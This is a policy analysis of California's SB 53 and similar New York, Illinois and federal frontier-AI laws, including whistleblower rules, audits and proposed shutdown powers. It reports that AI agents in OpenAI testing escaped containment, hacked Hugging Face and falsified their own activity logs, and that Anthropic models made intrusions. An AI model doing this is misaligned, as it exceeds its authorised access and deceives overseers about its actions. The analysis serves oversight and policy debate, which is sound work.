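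The incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm. The better reading is that it did, so OpenAI would have had to report it. The danger from a capable model depends partly on whether anyone is containing it, and for a time these agents were active on the internet with reduced safeguards. OpenAI could still argue that the hack revealed a risk without adding to it, since the models had the same abilities before and after. The reading is also uncertain because a break-in at one company is much less serious than mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

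The 72-hour deadline might have mattered most before the attack. If the irregular activity that OpenAI noticed in May already met the definition, the attorney general would have learned of it weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. Officials would still have had to understand the report, and persuade a court if they wanted to stop the tests, so the bill could have required OpenAI to report the hack without preventing it.

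Nathan Calvin of Encode made the broader claim to Mission Local that SB 1047 would have let the state start setting up mandatory audits and required companies to take further measures against loss of control. An annual audit could easily have missed a weakness in a test environment that changed from month to month. The bill's duty of reasonable care seems more relevant, because the attorney general could have asked a court whether a careful company would have kept testing after the warnings in May.

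Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, replied that the governor had signed SB 53, which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs." This is only a partial answer, because the Department of Technology's annual review covers which models and developers fall under the law, but not the definition of a critical safety incident, which excluded the hack.

### OpenAI's request and the attorney general's subpoena

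On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, the first major developer to do so according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). News reports described this as a reversal because the company had lobbied against the bill in 2025. However, its letter to Newsom that year had asked for changes rather than a veto.

OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for signs of a serious incident. It defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past another party's security and expose that party's confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

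SB 53's incident rules don't exempt models under evaluation, so extending the law to those models would not by itself have made the hack reportable. The request's new definition of an incident matters more, because it requires no injury. If California also made such incidents reportable, the Hugging Face hack would qualify, but a model shutting down a hospital's computers without exposing anything confidential might not. The monitoring duty would help with the problem that Anthropic's search exposed, since a company that isn't watching its tests won't know of incidents to report.

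Some observers suspected OpenAI of trying to burden its competitors. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, a chief executive, who said that smaller rivals might not be able to absorb the cost of such rules as easily. OpenAI said that its tighter security had needed "substantial engineering work" and had delayed its research. It had already done much of that work, so it would gain if the law required everyone else to do the same.

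The suspicion is reasonable, but it is a weak argument against the proposal. A company that can afford to train a model with more than 10^26 operations can probably afford to monitor the model during tests. If the legislature worried about startups, it could apply the rule only to large frontier developers, as it did with most of SB 53. OpenAI would bear the cost along with the other large developers.

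The request came ten days before the legislature's deadline for passing bills that year, which left almost no time to act on it. In November, after Newsom had issued his executive order on AI safety, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also wrote that California would need to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

Attorney General Rob Bonta had meanwhile opened an investigation into the hack, and around the start of October he subpoenaed OpenAI. SB 53 contains no subpoena power, but California's Government Code lets the heads of state departments, including the attorney general, demand documents and testimony when they investigate possible violations of state law, even before they file a lawsuit.

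The investigation therefore doesn't depend on whether the hack was reportable. OpenAI could have violated SB 53 in other ways, such as by breaking a promise in its framework about internal use or making a misleading statement about its safeguards. Other state laws, such as the one on unlawful business practices, could also apply. A subpoena could give the state the records on OpenAI's own conduct that the outside investigators had agreed not to examine, though it doesn't mean Bonta has found a violation.

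### Whom the whistleblower rules protect

An OpenAI employee worried by the activity in May could have reported it to the state, even though the company had no duty to. SB 53's protection would have depended on the employee's job, who received the warning and what it contained.

The law's special protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish these employees for reporting a problem to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague in a similar role who has the authority to investigate or correct it, and may not use a contract or company policy to prevent such reports. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated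 SB 53.

California's general whistleblower statute covers reports of lawbreaking, and SB 53's main addition is protection for warnings about danger. This protection is also broader than SB 53's incident rules, because the danger can come from a model of any size, as long as a frontier developer is responsible for it.

Large frontier developers must give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. The company must send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing.

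Employees who suffer retaliation can sue. They must first show that their protected disclosure more likely than not contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can temporarily block the action while the case continues and must consider whether it would deter other employees from speaking up. Employees who win can also recover legal fees.

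SB 1047 would have protected more whistleblowers than SB 53 does. It covered employees in general, corporate officers, and the contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks. According to California Assembly staff, the September 2025 amendments to SB 53 removed contractors and limited the protection to employees who work on safety risks.

The San Francisco Public Press, in *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*, objected that the late changes had narrowed the protected group too far. An engineer who maintains the computers on which tests run might notice a model's unexpected traffic before any safety researcher does. SB 53's special protection doesn't cover that engineer, or a contractor who makes the same discovery. The company also decides which employees are responsible for these risks, so it has some influence over who qualifies.

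A defender of the law told the newspaper that it aimed for a "balance" between protecting the public and respecting the laboratories' concerns. The companies wanted to keep their trade secrets and feared that whistleblowers would drag them into disputes. These concerns explain the law's limits on who may receive a disclosure better than its limits on who may make one. A report to the attorney general is exempt from the public records law, and an engineer's report is no more likely to leak than a safety researcher's.

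A better defense is that SB 53 leaves the general whistleblower statute in place for all employees and gives them more to report under it, including a large developer's breach of its own framework. The engineer could therefore report such a breach to the attorney general and be protected under the older statute, even without belonging to the safety team. Protection is weakest for employees outside that team who see a serious danger that violates neither the framework nor any law.

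### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust." According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

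The three would probably count as covered employees under SB 53 if their work included assessing the risk of critical safety incidents. But the law protects disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, and METR is a private nonprofit. A claim based only on what they told METR would therefore probably fail, even if the information concerned a catastrophic risk.

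A claim based on warnings they gave inside OpenAI would be stronger. If they had told a manager about a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53, and the warning contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway over the sensitive information. The outcome would then depend on whether OpenAI had also dismissed employees for similar breaches when they had raised no safety concerns.

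## Similar laws in New York and Illinois, and federal attempts to override them

New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws since Newsom signed SB 53, and both require much the same disclosure as California. New York's legislature also passed a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, which California had rejected, but New York's governor had it removed. Illinois's law also requires a yearly independent audit, another provision California had rejected. The White House and some members of Congress have been trying to override state AI laws, but Congress has not yet passed a federal law to replace them.

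### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before SB 53 became law. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* shows that that version borrowed much from SB 1047, the bill Newsom had vetoed. It used SB 1047's compute and cost tests for a frontier model. It would have required developers to have a safety and security protocol before release and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm."

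Gluck calls this ban "strict liability", which is misleading. Under strict liability, a company must pay damages even if it was careful, but this ban covered only unreasonable risks.

The New York bill was better drafted than SB 1047 in two respects. It covered some smaller models made by distillation (training a model to imitate a larger one) if the computing cost more than $5 million. Its definition of an incident also included events that gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, while SB 1047 required the event itself to increase the risk. Under the New York wording, OpenAI would have gained little by arguing that the Hugging Face hack only revealed a danger.

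The reports were to go to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. A July 2025 commentary from the Carnegie Endowment described them as reports to the public, which overstates how open the process would have been.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it early the next year. New York governors often negotiate changes this way, so the law that takes effect may differ a lot from the bill passed in June. The amendments removed the ban on release. They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. They also replaced the spending threshold with California's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. The hypothetical startup described earlier, which has an expensive model but low revenue, would have had all the duties in the June version but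 is exempt from the main ones under the amended law.

Hochul presented the law as building on California's. Campaign spending by the AI industry, some of it aimed at the bill's Assembly sponsor, may have been another reason the bill was narrowed.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article on the payments news site The Paypers, reports that large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and that the state has already opened registration for them. California allows 15 days, but New York's shorter deadline helps only with incidents that developers are required to report.

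### Illinois and the return of the audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, WGLT, 2026). Dougherty describes the law as modeled on California's and New York's. It takes effect at the start of 2027.

The main addition in Illinois's SB 315 is an audit requirement. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls SB 315 the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. California's legislature had dropped a similar requirement from SB 53.

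The Illinois bill passed the legislature with broad support, Edinger (2026) reported in *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*. Pritzker blamed special interests for the failure of Congress and the president to pass a similar law, Dougherty writes. Audits also have support from both parties in Washington. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives that July, would require them nationally, but its sponsors want the federal requirement to replace Illinois's.

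Illinois legislators had passed the bill by early June, before the Hugging Face hack, so the hack can't be why the audit survived there. The actual reason is unclear, but Illinois has less of the industry to lose than California, and by 2026 its legislators had two enacted laws to build on. An audit may also have seemed like a modest addition once companies already had to publish and follow a plan.

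An auditor who checks a developer under Illinois law will mostly check safety practices that also protect Californians, whether or not California requires its own audit. How much the auditor finds will depend on its access, as it did in METR's reviews of Anthropic.

### The three laws compared

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 |
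| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developers |
| Disclosure | Safety framework and model reports | Safety framework | Safety framework |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Within 72 hours | Required |
| Independent audits | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
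| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Civil penalties |

AEI describes transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the common basis of all three laws. SB 1047's ban on dangerous releases and its much larger fines passed New York's legislature, but the governor did not accept either.

Other states have considered similar bills. The Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an "emerging consensus" on published safety frameworks that includes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. A bill in Utah failed, partly because of pressure from the federal government.

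### The moratorium, the executive order and the lawsuits

The first attempt to override state AI laws was a budget bill that the House passed in May 2025. It would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI models for ten years, without replacing those laws. The Senate voted 99–1 in July to remove this moratorium. If it had become law, California could still have passed SB 53, but the attorney general could not have enforced it. Republicans tried again that November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, but failed.

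President Trump then acted without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In a statement that day, *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation*, Governor Newsom's office listed California's rules on frontier models and catastrophic harms among the laws under threat. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers the year that followed.

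An executive order cannot cancel a state law. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, but the president can't make federal law by instructing the Justice Department. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has made this argument against each of the administration's moves. The task force can still ask a judge to strike down a state law, however, and a state may give in before the judge rules.

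Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which mainly concerned discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. Before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a milder law based on giving people notice. The suits may not have been the only reason, since the state's legislators had been uneasy about the act for some time. EPIC complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements."

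A Broadband Breakfast article of 29 November 2026 mentions no suit against SB 53, RAISE or SB 315. SB 53 would probably be harder to challenge in court than Colorado's act was. The argument that it burdens trade between states is weak after the Supreme Court's decision on California's pork rules. A free-speech claim might be stronger, because SB 53 makes companies publish their views on risk. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. California would answer that safety practices are factual matters that states have long required companies to disclose.

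Two more federal efforts in 2026 also produced no statute. On 20 March the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." Such a law would probably have overridden most or all of SB 53. In July the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, sought comments on a proposed policy statement that federal law already overrides acts like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. SB 53 is an unlikely target in any case, since it is hard to see how publishing a safety plan would conflict with consumer protection law.

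Political pressure has had more effect on bills that had not yet passed. In Utah, a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican, died in the state senate after the administration called it "unfixable" in a letter, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia later unseated a state senator. But ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after Trump had warned them not to.

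### The FRONTIER Act

The most serious threat to SB 53 is a federal bill that would preempt state laws but regulate frontier developers more strictly than SB 53 does. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a preemption bill. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, he persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who said the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model had moved her to act.

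They released a draft in June 2026 that would have restricted state laws on AI development for three years. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter" (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Washington Examiner).

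The narrower FRONTIER Act followed on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party. One sponsor, Scott Peters, had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047.

The bill borrows SB 53's compute threshold and its definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, and then goes further. According to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would:

- let a federal official set minimum requirements for safety frameworks;
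- require large developers to undergo a compliance audit every year;
- require the very largest to hire a federally licensed body to judge whether their safeguards are adequate;
- allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day;
- let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model, or its use, if it poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

Because this bill's fines accrue daily, a company that failed to publish its framework for 30 days could owe $30 million. In California, the same failure would arguably be one violation, with a maximum fine of $1 million. The bill would also cover some startups that SB 53 mostly doesn't apply to, because a developer with as little as $50 million in revenue over three years counts as "large" if it spent at least $1 billion on AI development in that time.

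Unlike SB 53, the FRONTIER Act counts theft of a model's weights and loss of control as critical safety incidents even if nobody is hurt, according to the bill's text published by Rep. Trahan's office (2026). The Hugging Face hack in July would almost certainly have been reportable under the bill as a loss of control. After the hack, one of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing models, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

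In exchange, Section 9 would stop states from adopting or enforcing any law that puts "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office, the clause is aimed at SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. But "new" could mean obligations that go beyond the federal ones, or obligations that a state adopts after the federal law passes. On the second reading, SB 53 would survive. A court would probably give some weight to the sponsors' stated purpose, but the summary isn't legally binding, and judges have often refused to override state laws on the basis of an ambiguous word.

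If the sponsors' reading prevailed, SB 53 would lose its requirements for frameworks, model reports and incident reports. The whistleblower protections might remain, since they fit none of the three areas. States would also keep general laws that don't target AI developers, rules for businesses that use AI, protections for minors, and control over what their agencies buy.

Section 9 does not mention bans on release, shutdown requirements or liability for harm. Read literally, it would override SB 53, the milder law that Newsom signed, but still let California pass the strictest parts of SB 1047, which he vetoed. The sponsors are very unlikely to have intended this. A court might well find that such state rules conflict with the federal scheme, especially given its new power to suspend a model, but the bill as introduced does not settle the question.

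### One rulebook or several

Supporters of preemption argue that a company should not have to satisfy a different regulator in every state. Rep. Obernolte's office said the FRONTIER Act would create a uniform national standard and "prevent a patchwork of state regulations." Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the Computer & Communications Industry Association as leading the industry's side of the argument. The association was one of the trade groups that had asked for changes to SB 53.

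Supporters of the state laws reply that there is little patchwork. The three laws are similar enough to work as one standard. A developer can publish one framework for all of them, and if it reports every incident within 72 hours, it will usually satisfy California as well. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* treats the New York law as a copy of California's, which is a fair description after the amendments Hochul negotiated.

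The reply seems right about disclosure, since sending a similar report to three states costs very little for a company with $500 million in revenue. The remaining patchwork objection is about future laws. If Illinois required an auditor to use one set of tests and another state required a different set, a developer would have to pay for both. If one state banned the release of a model that the others allowed, the developer might have to withdraw it from that state or from the whole country.

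The reply also doesn't address a problem of democratic control. When near-identical state laws form a national standard, the strictest state sets it. Illinois has in effect decided that companies based in California will have audits, and Californians had no vote on it. But Congress can change that whenever it agrees on a federal rule, and the lack of a federal rule is a poor argument for having no rule at all. The 2025 moratorium is therefore much harder to defend than the FRONTIER Act, which would at least replace the state rules it removed.

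Trahan has since moved toward a compromise. According to Broadband Breakfast, on 19 November 2026 she proposed what she calls "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. California could then go further than Congress, but there would be disputes over which law is more protective. For example, a state might give companies one day to report an incident but count only incidents that caused injury, while the federal law allowed more time but also counted near misses. Each law would be stricter in one respect, and somebody would have to decide which applied.

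### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard has become more likely. A moratorium like the one proposed in 2025 now has little chance. The Chamber of Progress, a tech industry group that opposed SB 1047, has called on the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*).

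Any bill still needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to favor a light-touch law. The threat could equally produce no law, because a president who wants to override the states and a Congress that wants to protect stricter state rules may not agree on a text.

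The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. New York's law takes effect two days earlier, on 1 January.

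## The return of shutdown and audit proposals in 2026

In September 2026, two years after he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed two laws on outside checks of AI systems. He also ordered state agencies to study tougher measures, including the shutdown requirement that SB 1047's opponents had called a "kill switch". The agencies reported in November. Their recommendations would give the state more power over AI developers than SB 1047 would have. None of them is law yet, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

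### SB 813 and AB 1405

SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a state system for certifying "independent verification organizations", which have the technical expertise to review AI models for safety risks and recommend ways to reduce them. The Manteca Bulletin's *Newsom signs McNerney's bill to assess potential AI safety risks* calls it the first framework of its kind in the country. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law. It also sets standards for the auditors' independence, transparency and integrity.

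Suppose a developer promises in its SB 53 framework to run three tests for whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. An auditor would check whether the developer ran them, because SB 53 requires it to follow its framework. A verification organization could also assess whether three tests are enough.

Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 requires a developer to hire an auditor or a verification organization. Under SB 813, a developer chooses whether to have an assessment, and a favorable one carries only limited weight in court. AB 1405 regulates auditors rather than the companies they audit. A developer can therefore still publish a framework and release a model without having an outsider check the framework or test the model.

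Under a voluntary system, the companies with the worst safety practices have the least reason to take part. Even a careful company may decide that an assessment is not worth the cost if it offers little protection in a lawsuit. But the two laws do address one objection to the audits the legislature cut from SB 53, which was that the field had few standards. If California later makes outside checks compulsory, it can require companies to use a certified organization instead of any consultant they like.

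The certification system doesn't exist yet. Under the accelerated deadlines in California's Executive Order N-9-26, the Government Operations Agency has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria and procedures for organizations that want to apply, and until 1 December 2027 to set up the rules for auditors.

### Executive Order N-9-26

Newsom signed the order on 18 September 2026. Its preamble cites attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI products, and AI agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. The best-known case was the Hugging Face hack, which SB 53 had not required OpenAI to report.

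Kuang, who covered the order for CalMatters that day, called it a "change of tune" and attributed the change to growing public alarm. A researcher had recently resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone, and former colleagues had publicly agreed. The week before the order, several industry leaders had endorsed a call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to slow AI development. President Trump dismissed such calls as a "conspiracy".

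The order gave the Government Operations Agency and Cal OES until 16 November to advise on four possible changes to state law. They had to consider whether each was technically feasible and likely to work:

- requiring large frontier developers to host verification organizations in their laboratories, for periodic audits and evaluations;
- requiring independent verification of the frameworks, reports and risk assessments that developers file under SB 53;
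- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, which a verification organization would check on an ongoing basis;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include a range of loss-of-control incidents, such as the recent hacks.

The order imposed no new safety rules on developers, although some headlines said it did, as CBS News made clear in *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. A governor can direct state agencies, but a new duty on private companies generally needs a statute.

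On 23 September, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) named four advisers: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer who had worked at Google and Twitter; Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who studies how to regulate AI; Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who had advised the federal AI Safety Institute. They had less than eight weeks for their work, while the group Newsom appointed in 2024, which included Fei-Fei Li, a prominent opponent of SB 1047, took almost nine months to finish its report.

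### What the November report proposes

The Government Operations Agency released its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. The table compares the report's main proposals, as the Governor of California summarized them, with the vetoed bill and the law now in force.

| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, in force | November 2026 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Developer writes its own plan but must take reasonable care | Developer writes its own framework | State sets baseline standards |
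| Outside checks | Yearly audit of compliance | None required | Independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment |
| Incident reports | Required even if nobody is hurt | Mostly required only after injury or catastrophe | Wider than SB 53 |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut a model down | No requirement | Developer needs a verified shutdown protocol, and the state can order a shutdown |
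| AI that designs its successor | No specific rule | No specific rule | State can cap its development and use |
| Liability for harm | Attorney general can sue for damages | None | Not among the proposals |

The first proposal is for the state, rather than the companies, to set baseline standards. This goes further than SB 1047, which let developers choose their own tests and safeguards. It also departs from his September order, which had suggested that verification organizations would decide which standards were adequate. The change seems wise, because verification organizations might compete for developers' business by accepting lower standards, and a minimum set by the state would limit that.

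The difficulty is deciding what the standards should contain. In 2024, Anthropic opposed detailed rules because the science was changing too quickly, and METR's recent reviews show that experts still disagree about what a company's tests prove. It would be easy to write and check a standard such as "keep models under test away from the open internet", but much harder to write and check one that specifies how much evidence is needed to show that a model won't deceive its developer.

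The governor's summary applies the standards to "all AI companies", but this can't mean that a two-person company would have the same duties as OpenAI. In the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing frontier AI, welcomed a more precise recommendation. Under it, heavy investment in AI research and development would be enough to make a company a large frontier developer, whatever its revenue. This would close a gap in SB 53, which places only the lighter duties on the startup in the earlier example, which has an expensive model but little revenue. A spending test could give that startup the full set, as SB 1047 would have done.

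### Compulsory verification

SB 1047 would have required yearly audits, mainly to check whether the developer had complied with the bill. The November report calls for independent safety testing at every stage from training to deployment. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53, called the proposal "mandatory embedded evaluators". It is also more ambitious than the yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028.

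The events of 2026 are a fairly good argument for embedding evaluators in the labs. The investigators OpenAI let in after the hack could not examine the irregular activity the company had noticed in May. An evaluator already working there that month might have noticed it too, or at least could have asked about it, whereas a yearly audit would have caught it only by luck.

Evaluators who work inside a company for months may come to share its outlook, particularly if the company pays them and can replace them. Charlie Bullock of the legal research institute LawAI, who praised the report, noted that it does not specify who pays or selects the verification organizations. Bullock took this as an encouraging sign, presumably because it lets the legislature work out the details. But those details will largely determine whether the evaluators are independent. If developers paid into a state fund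 and the state assigned the evaluators, a company could not replace an evaluator for being critical, though the state would need to know enough to choose evaluators well.

There may also be too few qualified people. Verification organizations can't apply for certification until the state publishes its criteria, which may not happen until May 2027. If the legislature made verification compulsory early in the year, it would have to delay the requirement or let uncertified organizations do the work at first.

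### Wider incident reporting

The proposal to expand incident reporting is probably the easiest to put into law. In his order, Newsom asked for a definition that covered the recent hacks, and OpenAI itself had asked in August for rules on incidents during testing. Bullock wrote that the report's version was "very close to what I would've recommended", but warned that much depends on the legal wording.

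SB 53 did not cover the July hack, largely because its loss-of-control clause requires death or injury. If legislators deleted that condition, each developer would have to decide what "loss of control" means. An agent that deletes the wrong file has, in a sense, escaped its user's control, and the state can't read a report on every such case. A better test might be whether the model gained access to a system without authorization, or evaded a safeguard meant to contain it. Either test would cover the Hugging Face hack. The first would probably also cover Anthropic's three intrusions, in which the models had not escaped any containment.

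### A shutdown capacity and a shutdown power

SB 1047 would have required a developer to be able to shut down a model it controlled, but mostly let the developer decide when to do so. The November report keeps this requirement as a shutdown protocol that outsiders verify, and adds a power for the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

The capacity to shut down a model matters even if no one has the power to order a shutdown, because a company that discovers a dangerous model may want to stop it and find that it can't do so quickly. An order would also be of little use if the company couldn't carry it out. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an article for companies' risk officers, recommends recording who can disable a system, how long it takes and what else stops working, and then holding a drill. A verifier would have to check roughly the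 same things. The agents in the OpenAI hack reportedly falsified some of their own activity logs, so a verifier could not rely only on the model's records to confirm that every copy had stopped.

Under SB 1047, the attorney general would have needed to convince a judge that a company was violating the law and that serious harm was likely. An emergency power would presumably let the state act first, even against a company that had broken no rule, and the company would then have to go to court to get its model back. This would give the state much more authority, though health officials have similar powers over contaminated food. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Reich, one of the advisers, complained that a developer's staff cafeteria gets more oversight than its models. The comparison exaggerates a little,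 since SB 53 does regulate the models, but no California official can inspect or shut down a frontier model the way an inspector can enter and close a cafeteria.

Courts can sometimes issue emergency orders within about a day, which weakens the argument for letting the state act without a court order, but the hacks strengthen that argument because hundreds of agents can do a lot in a day. A reasonable compromise would let an official order a shutdown for a few days and require a judge's approval to extend it.

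A state order telling a developer to shut down an open model could not reach copies that other people have downloaded, and SB 1047's shutdown duty had the same limit. Open models are therefore one reason to agree with the title of a guest commentary CalMatters published in October, *California will need more than a 'kill switch'* (2026). The only effective control on those models comes before release.

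### What would trigger a shutdown

The most practical objection to the emergency power is that nobody outside government would know what might trigger it. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) says the proposal would let officials shut down AI systems "they deem dangerous". Bureau of AI argues that "emergency" is a matter of judgment and cannot be measured, so officials would have to interpret it under pressure with whatever evidence they had.

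Bureau of AI based its objection on official summaries rather than the full 85-page report. Bullock had expected the shutdown section to be "kind of silly" but was pleasantly surprised after a first reading and thought it gave useful guidance on how such powers should work. The report's guidance is not binding, however, so the objection will apply to any bill that leaves out the criteria.

A precise legal trigger, such as a certain number of compromised computers, might force officials to leave a dangerous model running until it reached that number. The right amount of evidence also depends on what a shutdown would cost. Suppose that switching off a widely used model for a week would cost its customers $500 million, and that the disaster officials fear would cost $20 billion. The shutdown is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of the disaster by more than 2.5 percentage points. If the model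 were an internal prototype, and stopping it for a week would cost only $5 million in delayed research, a reduction of more than 0.025 percentage points, or one chance in 4,000, would be enough.

Suspending a test disrupts less than taking a public product offline, so the law could set a much lower standard for it. OpenAI's hack began in a test, so suspending the test could have stopped it, provided the state had known about the earlier incidents. Officials can't use this power unless someone tells them about the danger, so it probably requires wider incident reporting.

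Officials could also misuse a vague power. A governor might threaten to shut down the product of a company that had criticized the administration, or hesitate to act against a large donor. Written criteria, a named decision-maker and a published explanation after each order would make both kinds of misuse harder, although some details might have to stay confidential for security.

### Capping AI that designs its own successor

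The proposal on recursive self-improvement has no real precedent in either bill. The governor's office defines this as a scenario in which an AI model can design its own successor without human input. If the successor is better at designing models, it could produce a still better one, and people might lose the ability to understand or control the result. The report recommends that the state be able to cap the development and use of such systems, and that companies be open about how far they have automated their research.

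Bullock summarized this as "BANNING RECURSIVE SELF-IMPROVEMENT", and Newsroom America also called it a ban. But the governor's office described a power to cap recursive self-improvement. The state could leave that power unused or set a limit that allowed a good deal of automation.

The definition will be hard to apply. "Without human input" might exclude a system in which AI does nearly all the research and an engineer approves the final design in five minutes. A definition that covered any use of AI in building AI would restrict ordinary programming tools. A workable rule would probably have to measure how much AI speeds up a company's research, or require people to review specific decisions. The measurement is already in dispute. In November, METR thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold for automated research, but Anthropic was less ready to conclude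 this.

That uncertainty is a good reason to begin with disclosure and outside monitoring. AVERI wants verification organizations to make monitoring steps toward recursive self-improvement their first priority. A cap set now would rest on poor information. But if self-improvement went quickly, the state might not have time to pass a law after the evidence became clear. Giving an agency the power in advance, but requiring it to gather evidence first, partly addresses both problems.

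### Support for the report

The published praise for the report is strong but one-sided, because the governor's office collected much of it. AVERI, Bullock and Woodside praised it, as did Andrew Freedman of Fathom, who favors independent verification and called the report "a detailed roadmap" for putting verification into practice. Jay Shooster of Citizen Safe AI thought Newsom could become one of the most important people in history if the recommendations became law. These reactions show that advocates of stricter rules take the report seriously, but not how much opposition a bill would face.

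Developers' statements from late summer do not establish that they support these proposals. OpenAI had asked for monitoring and better security during testing, and other industry leaders had endorsed a slowdown in general terms. A company can want both and still oppose a law that lets a state official shut down its main product. In 2024, much of the industry said it favored regulation in principle and then objected to nearly every duty in SB 1047.

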